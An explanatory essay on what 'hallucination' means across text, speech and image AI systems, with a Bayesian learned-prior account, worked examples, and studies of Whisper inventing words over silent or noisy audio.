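# Does one concept of hallucination cover text, speech and image generation?

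## What does hallucination mean in text, speech and image work?

In artificial intelligence, hallucination commonly refers to output that looks plausible but has no support in the system's input or in the facts. Researchers use the word when a chatbot states something false, a speech recogniser transcribes words nobody spoke, or imaging software draws anatomy the patient does not have. They disagree about what the term covers, and some want to drop it.

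In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) ran the large-v3 version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text model, on 42 clips of room tone, the faint background sound of a place where no one is talking. The correct transcript of such a clip is empty. Whisper produced words for 61.9% of the clips and some output for all 42, even if only a full stop.

Scans can go wrong in a similar way. In *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026) cut the resolution of a CT image by a factor of four, then used a neural network to enlarge and sharpen it. The result showed two loops of bowel where the original had a single continuous loop, and a plaque-like structure that the original lacked. The marks an implant leaves on a scan look like faults even without a clean version for comparison, but the second loop looked like bowel, and the error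 was evident only when the image was compared with the original.

A language model takes a text prompt and produces more text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-source model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

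One finds the error in the transcript by listening to the recording, which is also the transcript's source, meaning an input whose content the output should preserve. The scan's source is the coarse image, but that image may fit one loop or two equally well, so one has to check the scan against the patient's body, for which the sharp original image stands in. The birthday has no source, because the prompt contains only a name and a question, so one has to check the answer against facts about the world. The recording, the body and the world are each a reference, or ground truth, which is what one judges an output against.

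### How the word travelled

Psychologists used the word first. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) adopts Blom's definition, in which a hallucination is something a waking person perceives without a cause outside the body. An illusion is a distorted perception of something real. By these definitions, the empty-room transcript is closest to a clinical hallucination, because the system produced words when there was no speech. The extra bowel loop is closer to an illusion, because the network turned one real loop into two. The birthday example involves nothing like perception.

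Computer-vision researchers adopted the word "hallucination" in a positive sense. In 2000 Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade used it for enlarging small, blurred pictures of faces. A picture of a face only a few pixels across does not record the edge of a lip, so a program has to supply one from what it has learned about other faces. The technique became known as "face hallucination". Ji and colleagues date the term's arrival in the field to this work, though Eric Mjolsness had already used it in a doctoral thesis in 1986. Others applied it to inpainting, which fills holes in a picture, and to generating new pictures. In all these uses, the invention was intended. The network that doubled the bowel loop was doing the same job as a face-enlarging program, but plausible invented detail that improves a family photograph may mislead a surgeon in a medical image.

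The word "hallucination" took on its negative sense in machine translation. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) applied it to translations "completely untethered from the source material", which *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) treats as its original sense. Translation researchers use the word narrowly, so a mistranslated verb does not qualify. *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) places hallucinations at the extreme end of translation errors and identifies two prominent forms: output detached from the source sentence and output that repeats itself. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) applies the same restriction and warns that hallucinations in translation are unlike those in summarising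 or question answering.

In image captioning, a caption counts as a hallucination if it names even one object that is not in the picture. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, show a photograph of a woman on her phone that a captioning system described as showing her on a bench, though there is no bench. They checked captions for 80 common kinds of object and found that between 7.4% and 17.7% named one that was absent, depending on the system. Summarisation researchers soon broadened the term to cover any phrase the article does not support. Once people were putting questions to chatbots with no document attached, the definition no longer mentioned a source. Merriam-Webster's 2023 wording, which *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) quotes, requires only "a plausible but false or misleading response" from an AI system.

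Speech engineers already had a measure of error, the word error rate, which compares the output with a correct transcript that has words in it. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) distinguishes hallucination from this kind of error because, when a clip has no speech, the correct transcript is empty and any text counts as hallucination. The measured rate still depends on what counts as text. Whisper large-v3 hallucinated on every room-tone clip if a lone full stop counts, and on 61.9% of them, as reported above, if only words count. According to Zolkepli, this is why published rates for the same model on the same audio differ more than tenfold.

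*On hallucinations in AI-generated content for nuclear medicine imaging (the DREAM report)* (2025) finds no consensus in medical imaging either. It recommends a narrow definition, limited to realistic abnormalities or artefacts that reference scans show to be false. Kc and colleagues also count the removal of real structures, which they call subtractive hallucination. The narrow definition, like Merriam-Webster's, requires an error to be plausible, but *Hallucinations in medical devices* (2025) describes what makes an error plausible as "frustratingly elusive".

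### Faithfulness and factuality

Faithfulness is agreement with the source, and factuality is agreement with the world. A summary that repeats a newspaper's mistake is faithful but not factual. Silently correcting the mistake would make the summary factual but unfaithful. Ji and colleagues recommend keeping the terms apart, and note that some researchers treat the source itself as the fact, which removes the distinction.

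Liu and colleagues imagine a model that is given a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and asked where he lives. If the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address, they expect a summarisation researcher to call the reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, and a question-answering researcher to disagree because the reply is true.

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) examined the difference between unsupported and false content in summaries. Four systems wrote a one-sentence summary of each of 500 BBC articles, and the study added the introductory sentence that a BBC journalist had written for each article. Three annotators compared every summary with its article and, at this stage, marked any words the article did not support, whether or not they were true. A summary counted as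 containing a hallucination only if all three had marked at least one of the same words. By that measure, 73% to 79% of each system's summaries contained a hallucination, as did 77% of the journalists' sentences.

By this definition, journalists hallucinate about as often as the neural networks of 2020. The journalists added things they knew that the article left out, and Maynez and colleagues presumed these additions were true without checking them. When annotators used Wikipedia and Google to check the networks' additions from outside the article, over 90% turned out to be wrong. Maynez and colleagues conclude that additions are acceptable if they are true and improve the summary, and they remark that open-ended writing, such as a story, "requires the model to hallucinate". *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) also allows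 for true additions by labelling factual and non-factual hallucinations separately, although a factual hallucination is a contradiction under Merriam-Webster's definition.

*A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) applies the distinction between faithfulness and factuality to images generated from text prompts. An image of pears is unfaithful if the prompt asked for peaches, and an image of a laser beam passing through glass without bending is unfactual. Factuality matters little in transcription, because if a speaker says that Paris is in Spain, a good transcript should include the error.

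Researchers also divide hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic ones, but they define these terms differently. For Maynez and colleagues, an intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the source, and an extrinsic one adds material from outside it. Ji and colleagues present their definitions as a continuation of earlier work, but for them an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one can be neither confirmed nor refuted by it. For Kalai and colleagues, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the prompt. For example, when asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. An extrinsic hallucination contradicts the training data or external reality.

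These are not small differences. One of the BBC articles reports that Zac Goldsmith, a Conservative member of parliament, had won his party's nomination for mayor of London. Three phrases from machine summaries of it change category with the definition:

| Phrase in the summary | Maynez and colleagues | Ji and colleagues | Kalai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| "2016" as the year of the election (true, but not in the article) | extrinsic | extrinsic | no hallucination |
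| Goldsmith as a "former London mayoral candidate" (the article does not confirm it) | intrinsic | extrinsic | extrinsic if false, otherwise none |
| "Nigel" Goldsmith | extrinsic | intrinsic | intrinsic |

The reading of Ji and colleagues has become standard, as Liu and colleagues describe it, and is the safest one to assume where a paper does not define its terms. Under this reading, an extrinsic statement may be true. The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination fits speech badly. Words transcribed over silence are extrinsic because they come entirely from outside the recording, but they are also intrinsic because they contradict a recording that has no words in it.

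### The case against the word

Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, searched 14 databases for papers up to October 2023 that define AI hallucination. They collected 333 definitions and found no consistency among them, sometimes not even within one application. They also report two objections to the term that Østergaard and others raised in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*. The first is that the word is a misnomer, because an AI system has no senses and its errors come from data and prompts, whereas a patient's hallucinations occur without a stimulus. The second is that the word links a symptom of mental illness, especially schizophrenia, to everything people dislike about AI, which sets back efforts to reduce stigma.

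The point about stimuli holds for the invented birthday, but less well for Whisper and the empty room, where the problem is the missing stimulus. The point about senses is hard to dispute. Kalai and colleagues themselves say that the error "differs fundamentally from the human perceptual experience", though they still use the word. Ji and colleagues defend borrowing the term because a hallucination feels real to the person who has it, much as hallucinated text reads like genuine text.

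The leading alternative to "hallucination" is "confabulation", the clinical term for filling gaps in memory with invented material. It suits the birthday example well, but Maleki and colleagues point out that it also comes from psychiatry. They prefer "fabrication", though that word suggests intent. Some philosophers propose "bullshit", in Harry Frankfurt's sense of talk indifferent to the truth, but that term criticizes honesty more than accuracy. Most of these terms come from discussions of chatbots and fit image work less well. It would be odd, for example, to say that a network that enlarges images had confabulated a loop of bowel. Imaging researchers use other terms, including "fakes" and "false structures".

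### One cause or one definition

The claim that text, speech and image systems all hallucinate conflates the question of why they produce unsupported output with the question of which outputs should be called hallucinations.

Zolkepli attributes hallucination in speech work to the model's learned prior, which is what the model treats as likely output before it takes account of the particular input. The part of Whisper that produces text is a language model that takes the sound into account. When the sound gives little evidence, meaning information about the right output, the prior dominates and the model still produces fluent text. Bayes' rule states how the prior and the evidence should combine, and it is easy to give the same explanation for hallucinations about a blurred scan or an obscure birthday.

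One definition of hallucination can cover errors with different causes. Rohrbach and colleagues describe a captioning system that mentioned broccoli and a fork for a picture of a plate of food with no fork. A model that used only the picture predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, while a model that used only the preceding words ranked "fork" first. The fork therefore seems to have come from a prior about which words go together. Rohrbach and colleagues also name a second main cause, misrecognition, in which the system mistakes one object for another. Both errors count under the same definition because both put an object in the caption that is not in the picture.

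Conversely, even if the prior account were right everywhere, the same source could produce both true and false additions. One system that Maynez and colleagues tried, a version of GPT trained further on news summaries, described the Goldsmith article as the bid of "Conservative MP Zac Goldwin" to become Labour's candidate in the 2016 London mayoral election. Neither "Goldwin" nor "2016" is in the article, and both presumably came from the model's background knowledge of names and dates. The year is correct, but there is no Conservative MP called Zac Goldwin.

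Anyone who defines hallucination by its cause must count both additions, while anyone who defines it as plausible falsehood counts only Goldwin. An editor who wants the summary to contain nothing beyond the article will remove both, whatever their cause. A complete theory of the mechanism would not settle which of these people is right, because they disagree about what a summary is for. The same holds for the enlarged face and the enlarged scan, where the same technique adds detail that the photographer wants but the radiologist cannot accept.

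## How can a learned prior produce content the input does not support?

The standard formal account starts from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of each possible output for a particular input:

p(output | input) ∝ p(input | output) × p(output)

Statisticians call the left-hand side the posterior. The last term is the learned prior, which for a speech recogniser is roughly how often people say a given sentence. The middle term, the likelihood, accounts for the evidence. It is how probable the recording would be if the speaker had said that sentence. Applying the rule means multiplying the two terms for every candidate sentence and rescaling the results so that they add up to one.

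Now suppose the recording is so noisy that it would sound the same whatever the speaker had said. The likelihood is then equal for every sentence, so it cancels out in the rescaling and the posterior equals the prior. The most probable sentence will still be fluent, because the prior comes from fluent sentences. On this account, a system that has no way to return an empty result can invent content without any part of it malfunctioning, by correctly applying the rule to an input that carries no information.

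### Finding the prior in a real network

Some systems have separate parts for the prior and the evidence. In a noisy channel model, an idea that goes back to Claude Shannon, one component scores how well a candidate output explains the input and another scores how likely that output is in general. Yu, Blunsom and colleagues (2016), in *The Neural Noisy Channel*, used neural networks to build summarisers and translators this way. Most networks, however, learn the probability of an output given the input directly from pairs of inputs and correct outputs. They have no separate part that holds the prior, so researchers apply the split into prior and evidence afterwards to analyse them.

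Researchers usually estimate the prior by removing the input and seeing what the network still predicts. Meng, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2020), in *Internal Language Model Estimation for Domain-Adaptive End-to-End Speech Recognition*, did this for speech recognisers at Microsoft. The exact calculation would average the recogniser's predictions over every possible recording, which nobody can compute. They instead replaced the network's representation of the sound with zeros, so that it predicted each word from the preceding words alone. When they added an outside language model to the recogniser, subtracting the estimated prior cut word errors by up to 15.5% compared with leaving it in, so the estimate is informative. It is also rough. *Librispeech Transducer Model with Internal Language Model Prior Correction* (2021) reports that some other estimates worked better than zeros, and *Residual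 Language Model for End-to-end Speech Recognition* (2022) warns that the method may be inaccurate on speech unlike the training data, where knowing the prior's effect would be most useful.

Learning the posterior directly can also lead a network to underuse the input, which Yu and colleagues describe as inputs being "explained away". A network that writes a sentence word by word can often predict the next word from the words it has already written. Using the input then improves its predictions little during training, so the network can end up giving the input less weight than Bayes' rule would.

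The prior's effect is easier to see in image restoration, because many restoration systems keep the prior separate from the input. These systems use a diffusion model, which produces a picture by removing noise in many small steps. Each step combines a move towards pictures typical of the training data with a move towards agreement with the input. Jin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates*, changed only the first move, which comes from the prior. On photographs of faces with a large square cut out, people who could see the original preferred the changed system's version in 91.1% of the cases where they had a preference. In these systems, at least, some of the unfaithful content comes from the prior.

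### A worked example

Suppose a speaker gives a surname and a burst of noise falls on the middle consonant. The name must be either Wilson, with a prior probability of 0.95, or Wilton, with a prior probability of 0.05. The sound affects the choice between them only through the ratio of its probability under one name to its probability under the other.

Suppose a system gives the name Wilson a prior probability of 0.95 and Wilton 0.05. If the sound fits both names equally well, those probabilities don't change. If the sound fits Wilton twice as well, Wilton scores 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 against Wilson's 0.95, which gives it a probability of about 0.095. The system then reports Wilson with 90% confidence, although the sound fits Wilton better. If the sound fits Wilton 100 times as well, Wilton scores 5 against 0.95 and its probability rises to 0.84. Wilton becomes the more probable name only when the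 sound fits it more than 19 times as well, because Wilson starts out 19 times as probable.

When there is no evidence, the error rate depends on how the system chooses an output from the probabilities. If it always picks the likelier name, it is wrong 5% of the time. Many generators instead sample, drawing an output at random in proportion to its probability. A sampler is wrong when the speaker said Wilson and it drew Wilton, or the reverse, which happens 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5% of the time.

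The two methods also make different mistakes. In a thousand such recordings, about 50 speakers are called Wilton. A system that always picks the likelier name gets all 50 wrong but never writes Wilton for someone called Wilson. A sampler gets two or three of the 50 right by luck, but also writes Wilton for 47 or 48 of the 950 people called Wilson.

The same numbers can apply to a medical scan, with healthy tissue as the common reading and a small lesion as the rare one. If the coarse scan fits both equally well, a network that picks the likelier reading draws healthy tissue every time. It is right for 95% of patients but erases the lesion from every patient who has one. It would do the same if the scan favoured the lesion by 2 to 1. Nobody looking at the restored picture would notice, since most scans show healthy tissue. Using Bayes' rule this way keeps the number of errors low, but it doesn't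 account for how much worse it is to lose a lesion than to draw one that is not there.

A language model might be asked where a little-known footballer was born. Suppose 95% of players were born in the country whose league they play in. If the model associates nothing with the player's name, its likelier answer is that country, which is wrong for every player born abroad. In each of the three cases, the prior causes a single error that both adds the common thing and omits the rare one.

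A prior of 0.95 is unusually helpful. The birthday that DeepSeek-V3 got wrong three times is a harder case, because no date is much more common than any other. A guess based only on the prior is wrong about 364 times in 365, whether the system picks the most likely date or samples one.

Systems that restore pictures can also average the plausible originals. *Posterior Sampling for Image Restoration using Explicit Patch Priors* (Friedman and Weiss, 2021) shows a picture of a coloured shoe that has been converted to grey, with noise added. The restoration with the smallest average error is the mean of all the colours the shoe might have had, which is grey. Samples from the posterior are shoes in several plausible colours, at most one of which can match the original. The grey shoe contains no invented colour, but it is unlike the shoes the prior describes and looks poor as a photograph.

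When several samples show shoes of different colours, a viewer can tell that the input did not determine the colour. This does not work for the surname, because two samples agree 90.5% of the time even when the recording contains no evidence of it. Agreement between samples may therefore come from the prior alone.

### Measuring which parts of a picture came from the prior

Sampson and Melchior (2023), in *Spotting Hallucinations in Inverse Problems with Data-Driven Priors*, designed a score for this problem in images of galaxies, where sharpening may add structure that the telescope never recorded. The score compares the Fisher information in the prior with that in the likelihood. Here, Fisher information measures how sharply the logarithm of a probability curves downwards as a value moves away from its best estimate. If the telescope measured a pixel precisely, a small change to its brightness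 makes the data much less probable, so the likelihood's information is high. If the telescope did not measure the pixel, changing it does not affect the fit, and the information is zero.

For each pixel, the score is

information in the prior − information in the likelihood

A positive score marks the pixel as prior-dominated. For a bell-shaped curve, the information is one divided by the variance. Suppose the measurement determines a pixel's brightness with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the prior alone would determine it with a standard deviation of 0.5. The information is 100 in the likelihood and 4 in the prior, so the score is 4 − 100 = −96. If the measurement of that pixel is missing, the score becomes +4. The posterior's standard deviation would be a simpler measure, but Sampson and Melchior reject it because it does not show whether the confidence came from the data or from the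 prior.

A diffusion model trained on images of about 600,000 galaxies from a Subaru telescope survey restored one galaxy's image after its right half was deleted. The restored half looked reasonable. The score was negative on the left, where there were data, and positive over most of the right. For the complete image, the likelihood dominated in the bright centre and the prior began to dominate in the faint outskirts.

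Within the deleted half, the score was much lower near the galaxy's centre than towards the edge. Sampson and Melchior suggest this is because most galaxies in the training data are small, so the prior gives a high probability to outer pixels being almost black and constrains the inner ones much less. The system had no data for either region, but the score was highest where the prior was probably right and near zero where it was vague. The score therefore measures how strongly the prior determined a pixel's value, not the chance that the pixel is wrong. The method also needs an accurate model of the prior, because taking second derivatives magnifies the model's errors. Null-space maps, which mark content that a scanner cannot measure at all, do not need such a model.

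### The parallel with human hallucination

Psychologists have applied the same formula to human perception. On this view, people constantly fill in what their senses miss, usually correctly. *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (2025) presents illusions as a by-product of this habit. One of its examples is the sentence "More people have been to Russia than I have", which sounds fine at first but is hard to make sense of.

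The strong-prior theory of hallucination claims that people who hallucinate give their expectations too much weight. Powers, Mathys and Corlett (2017), in *Pavlovian conditioning-induced hallucinations result from overweighting of perceptual priors*, tested this by teaching people to expect a tone when they saw a checkerboard. Participants listened for a faint tone in white noise while the checkerboard appeared on a screen. Early in the session, the tone was often present and just loud enough to detect, so participants learned to associate it with the checkerboard. Later, the experimenters increasingly made the tone fainter or left it out. They counted a report of a tone when there was none as a conditioned hallucination.

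The study compared four groups: 15 people with a psychotic illness who heard voices, 14 with a similar illness who did not, 15 who heard voices daily but had no diagnosis, and 15 with neither. All four groups reported some tones that were not there. The people who heard voices reported more of them, and more confidently, whether or not they were ill. The groups differed only on trials with no tone or a very faint one. Brain areas that respond to real tones were also more active when participants reported an absent tone than when they correctly reported silence, which suggests that they heard something and were not merely guessing.

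Powers and colleagues then fitted a model with a parameter for the weight of the prior relative to the sound. A value of one means equal weight, and a higher value means the prior has more weight. The value was higher in the people who heard voices.

Later work supports the link but suggests it is weaker. Martin, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Individual threat-relevance accelerates belief-updating in conditioned hallucinations*, ran a preregistered online version with 447 people, using pictures of spiders or flowers in place of the checkerboard. People more prone to hallucinations reported hearing more tones that were not played and weighted the prior more heavily, but the standardised effects were only about 0.15 and 0.13. *The Predictive Coding Account of Psychosis* describes some evidence for a rival theory, in which priors are too weak and the brain therefore fails to damp down the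 signals of a person's own inner speech. *Refining mechanistic models of hallucinations for enhanced translatability* reports that a model in which a strong prior means slow learning from new evidence failed its tests for a plausible mechanism.

Even if the strong-prior theory is right about people, it describes a different fault from the one in the surname example. Everyone relies on expectation when there is little to hear. The theory is about people who do so too readily, which would depart from Bayes' rule with equal weights. The comparison helps separate a shortage of evidence from a failure to use it, but it is not evidence about how neural networks work.

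### Three predictions

Bayes' rule is an identity, and one can write the output probabilities of almost any system in its form, so the formula cannot be wrong and explains little by itself. Three testable predictions follow from the Bayesian account if we also assume that the prior reflects the training data and that the system gives the evidence roughly its proper weight.

If this account is right, systems will invent more as the evidence weakens. Noisy recordings, sparse scans and questions about obscure people should lead to more invention than clear recordings, complete scans and questions about famous people. Errors should increase gradually in a system that samples its output, and abruptly in one that always picks the likelier reading. In the surname example, the second kind of system gets every Wilton wrong as soon as the evidence falls below 19 to 1. If a system invented just as much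 from clear inputs as from poor ones, that would be evidence against this account.

If a learned prior is the source of invented content, that content should resemble what was common in the training data. A speech recogniser should fill noise with phrases that occur often in its training transcripts, and a network that restores scans should add ordinary anatomy. When Sampson and Melchior drew an artificial ring on an image of a galaxy, the prior pushed strongly towards removing it, because galaxies in the training data do not have such rings. Inventions unrelated to the training data would be evidence against this explanation.

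Giving the evidence more weight should reduce invention. This can be done by raising the likelihood to a power before multiplying it by the prior, and some decoding formulas work on a similar principle. Evidence of 2 to 1 for Wilton becomes 4 to 1 when squared, which raises Wilton's probability from 0.095 to 0.17. Wilton becomes more probable than Wilson only at the fifth power, when the evidence counts as 32 to 1. Reweighting cannot help when the input contains no evidence, because the likelihood ratio is then 1, and 1 raised to any power is still 1. If the power is very high, noise that happens to favor Wilton by 2 to 1 is enough to turn a real Wilson into a Wilton.

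### When the prior is not simply filling a gap

The restored half of the galaxy is a clear case of prior-dominated content, because the input contained no data for that half. Other invented content looks similar but has a different origin.

Sometimes the evidence is sufficient but the model gives it too little weight, which is called overridden evidence here. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested this in vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. The study used 554 pairs of pictures that differ in one countable feature, such as a normal rabbit and a rabbit with four ears, and asked for the number of that feature in each picture. People who saw each picture for a few seconds answered correctly for 98.9% of the normal pictures and 97.5% of the altered ones. Sixteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, averaged 91.6% on the normal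 pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. In 77% of their errors on altered pictures, the models gave the usual number. They gave it 64% to 67% of the time when a picture had missing parts, compared with 22% to 36% when it had extra ones.

*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) had already found the same pattern in five older models. All five answered perfectly on unaltered pictures but counted correctly only 17.05% of the time on altered ones, such as an Adidas logo with four stripes.

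Alzahrani and colleagues also told the models that some images were digitally altered and that they should count only what they saw, but average accuracy rose only to 53.8%. These instructions should have removed most of the reason to rely on the prior, although four-eared rabbits are so rare that trusting it over even a clear picture might otherwise be defensible. The study also found that the models' internal activity partly contained the information needed for the right answer. When a model gave the usual number, it had put less weight on the part of the picture that it had to count. The prior does not explain every mistake, since some errors were ordinary miscounts and accuracy fell as the numbers grew. Still, evidence that people use without effort was often available to the models and had too little influence on their answers.

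In other cases the prior itself is wrong about what is plausible, as when an image model draws a hand with six fingers. A model that had learned correctly from photographs of hands would almost never draw one, even if the prompt said nothing about fingers. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (2024) proposes that diffusion models fill the gaps between clusters of training examples with mixtures that belong to none of them. In a test with simple shapes, a model's internal representation passed through such a gap, and the resulting picture wrongly contained two squares. The same paper found extra and missing fingers in generated hands and interprets them in the same way. That interpretation fits the pictures, but the fingers alone do not prove it.

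A flawed prior can produce content that doesn't resemble common training data, contrary to the prediction that inventions will, and it needs a different fix. Giving the prompt more weight does little to correct a hand if the prompt never mentions fingers. These errors may also be easier to catch, because a viewer can see that a sixth finger is wrong without checking the input, which isn't true of the doubled loop of bowel. When an accurate prior fills a gap, its errors are plausible, so improving the prior may make the remaining errors harder to see.

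Whisper's transcripts of empty rooms show how difficult it can be to tell these causes apart. A recording of an empty room is strong evidence for an empty transcript, because room tone alone is improbable if somebody was talking and quite probable if nobody was. Bayes' rule with an accurate likelihood and a reasonable prior would therefore return an empty transcript. If Whisper writes words anyway, it may have given the recording too little weight, or its prior may give almost no probability to an empty transcript, as one would expect if nearly every clip in its training data contained speech.

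## Does the account explain invented words in speech systems?

Anyone can download Whisper, so researchers have been able to test it on hundreds of thousands of recordings in which nobody speaks.

### How Whisper produces text

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes Whisper, a speech recognition system trained on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet. Whisper processes 30 seconds of sound at a time, first converting it into a chart of the energy at each pitch over time. An encoder network turns the chart into numbers that represent the sound. A decoder network then writes the transcript one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses the encoder's numbers and the text so far to give every token in its vocabulary a probability. The transcript ends only when the decoder produces an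 end marker.

Radford and colleagues trained Whisper's decoder to begin with a special no-speech marker when a segment contains no speech, so Zolkepli's statement that silence is not a token Whisper can emit isn't quite right. They included such segments in the training data but sampled them less often than the rest, so Whisper was trained on fewer empty transcripts than its source recordings would have supplied.

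The probability of the no-speech marker was unreliable by itself. The software that Radford and colleagues wrote around the model therefore discards a segment only if that probability is above 0.6 and the average log-probability of the text is below −1, or roughly 37% per token. A phrase that the decoder rates as very likely is kept even when the no-speech probability is 99%. Zolkepli points out that some popular serving software leaves out these checks.

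Published results vary widely depending on how the no-speech marker is treated. Three teams ran large-v3 on UrbanSound8K, a set of 8,732 short clips of city noise. Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025), in *Calm-Whisper*, counted any text and found it on 99.97% of the clips. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, counted the clips that passed the two-part check and got 95.98%. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* gives 76.08%, after discarding every clip with a no-speech probability above 0.6.

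Wang and colleagues also tried a recogniser without a language-model decoder, which labels each short stretch of sound separately and has "blank" as one of its ordinary labels. It produced text for 13.52% of the same clips. The two systems learned from different data, so the decoder may not account for the whole gap, but the result is what one would expect if much of the invented text came from Whisper's language-model decoder.

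### Does invention increase as the evidence weakens?

Whisper generally invents more text when a recording contains less speech, as expected if the prior takes over when the evidence is weak. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) used recordings from AphasiaBank, a collection of interviews with people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. In April and May 2023, they sent 13,140 segments, averaging about ten seconds each, to OpenAI's online Whisper service. They then checked by hand the segments where two runs gave different text and Whisper's transcript was longer than the human one.

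"Careless Whisper" reports confirmed cases of invented phrases or sentences in 187 segments transcribed by Whisper, or 1.4%. Recordings with longer silences, which are common in aphasia, were affected disproportionately. The invented text was harmful in 38% of cases, for example because it described violence, made up a health condition or gave a fake web address. The true rate of invention was probably higher, since the method compares two transcriptions of each segment and misses any phrase that Whisper invents identically in both.

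The later paper *CrisperWhisper* (2024), which presents a version of Whisper that transcribes every word and hesitation, reports no harmful hallucinations on the segments that Koenecke and colleagues had identified, though the model repeated itself in a loop on ten of them. This result may overstate the improvement, because the segments were chosen for the original Whisper's failures and almost any other model would fail on fewer of them.

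Barański, Jasiński and colleagues ran a more controlled test in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025). They took 80 recordings that large-v3 transcribed correctly and added other sounds before the speech, after it, or both. One second of added sound led to a loop or a known stock phrase in 0.3% of cases, rising to 11.9% with ten seconds, 27.8% with twenty and 44.5% with thirty. When they also laid noise over the speech itself, the thirty-second rate was only slightly higher, at 46.1%. That noise was 9 decibels quieter than the speech and may have been too faint to hide many words, but the trigger here was clearly the stretches without speech.

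Recordings with no speech at all fit the account less well. A longer clip of pure noise gives more evidence that nobody is talking, so invented text should become less common as clips get longer. Barański and colleagues cut or extended 200 such clips and found that Whisper invented text for 52.1% of them at one second, 11.6% at ten, 27.4% at twenty and 62.3% at thirty. They suspect that the rise at longer lengths is related to Whisper's 30-second window. Zolkepli's 1,810 clips without speech also fit the account poorly. Large-v3 wrote words for 97.0% of 600 music clips and 89.9% of 1,168 clips of other sounds, but for a much smaller share of the 42 room-tone clips, which contain the least sound. The room-tone sample is small, however, and some of the music may contain singing.

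As with the empty room, the sound in these clips should have been enough to establish that they contain no words. The prior can explain which words Whisper outputs, but not why it outputs any words at all.

### Do the inventions resemble the training data?

Whisper often repeats the same phrases when it invents text. Barański and colleagues ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 files of noise, silence and everyday sounds, with speech and music removed, and got words or numbers for 40.3% of them. "Thank you" made up 24.76% of these outputs and "thanks for watching" 10.32%. Less frequent outputs included a credit to the Amara subtitling community and "hello everyone welcome to my channel". These phrases are common in online video, and the researchers conclude that Whisper learned them from video transcripts.

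Zolkepli merged four public collections of such output into a list of 40,891 phrases in 100 languages, including the Malay for "thank you for watching" and the Russian for "to be continued". On 4,421 real recordings in which a voice detector found no speech, 53.6% of large-v3's outputs exactly matched a phrase on the list. But the list overstates how much Whisper repeats itself. Of the 39,476 entries Zolkepli queued for speech synthesis, 35,594 had appeared only once, and many of these were long fragments, such as a remark about a car's mileage.

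Radford and colleagues had already seen a clear case of the same thing while developing Whisper. Early versions produced plausible names for speakers that were almost always wrong. Many transcripts on the internet name the speaker, but 30 seconds of audio seldom reveals who it is. A short round of further training on transcripts without names fixed the problem, so in this case changing the prior was enough.

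When the audio contains some speech, the invented words tend to follow from it. One AphasiaBank speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". In one run Whisper added a sentence about combining softened butter in a large mixing bowl, and in the other it added one about dipping sticks in egg wash. The decoder's prior favours words that usually follow those already written, so a mention of butter is enough to produce the kind of instructions heard in a cookery video.

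The effect of the search method also supports the account. Barański and colleagues compared taking the most likely token at each step with a search that tracks five candidate transcripts and returns the most probable. On the speech with added sounds, the five-candidate search raised the share of recordings with loops or stock phrases from 19.5% to 28.2%, and stock phrases made up a larger share of these errors. If the model had assigned the inventions low probability, the more thorough search should have reduced them.

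Another possible explanation for the stock phrases is mismatched training data. "Thanks for watching" is not especially common in English, but it is common at the end of videos, where there may be only music or silence. Aparin and colleagues suggest that some training segments paired such sounds with unrelated text. Radford and colleagues found many misaligned transcripts when they inspected their data, and removed the worst sources. If enough remained, Whisper would have learned to associate closing music with "thanks for watching". The phrase would then come from a mistaken association with the input, not from a prior that fills a gap. Replacing the encoder's output with zeros, as Meng and colleagues did with other recognisers, could test this. Phrases that still appeared would come from the prior.

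The sound has some influence on the output. "Meow" accounts for 0.48% of the outputs in the large test, and Whisper transcribed a barking dog as the word "dog" four times.

Loops are the clearest exception to the prediction that invented words resemble common training data, since ordinary transcripts do not repeat a phrase dozens of times. Zolkepli built clips in which a word or phrase occurs a known number of times. In the worst 5% of transcripts from turbo, a smaller and faster version of large-v3, the word or phrase appeared at least 18 times as often as in the recording. This probably happens because the decoder bases each token on the text it has already produced, so each repetition makes another more likely. Every step then follows the prior for the next word, although the transcript as a whole would be very improbable given the training data.

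### Quiet models and lost speech

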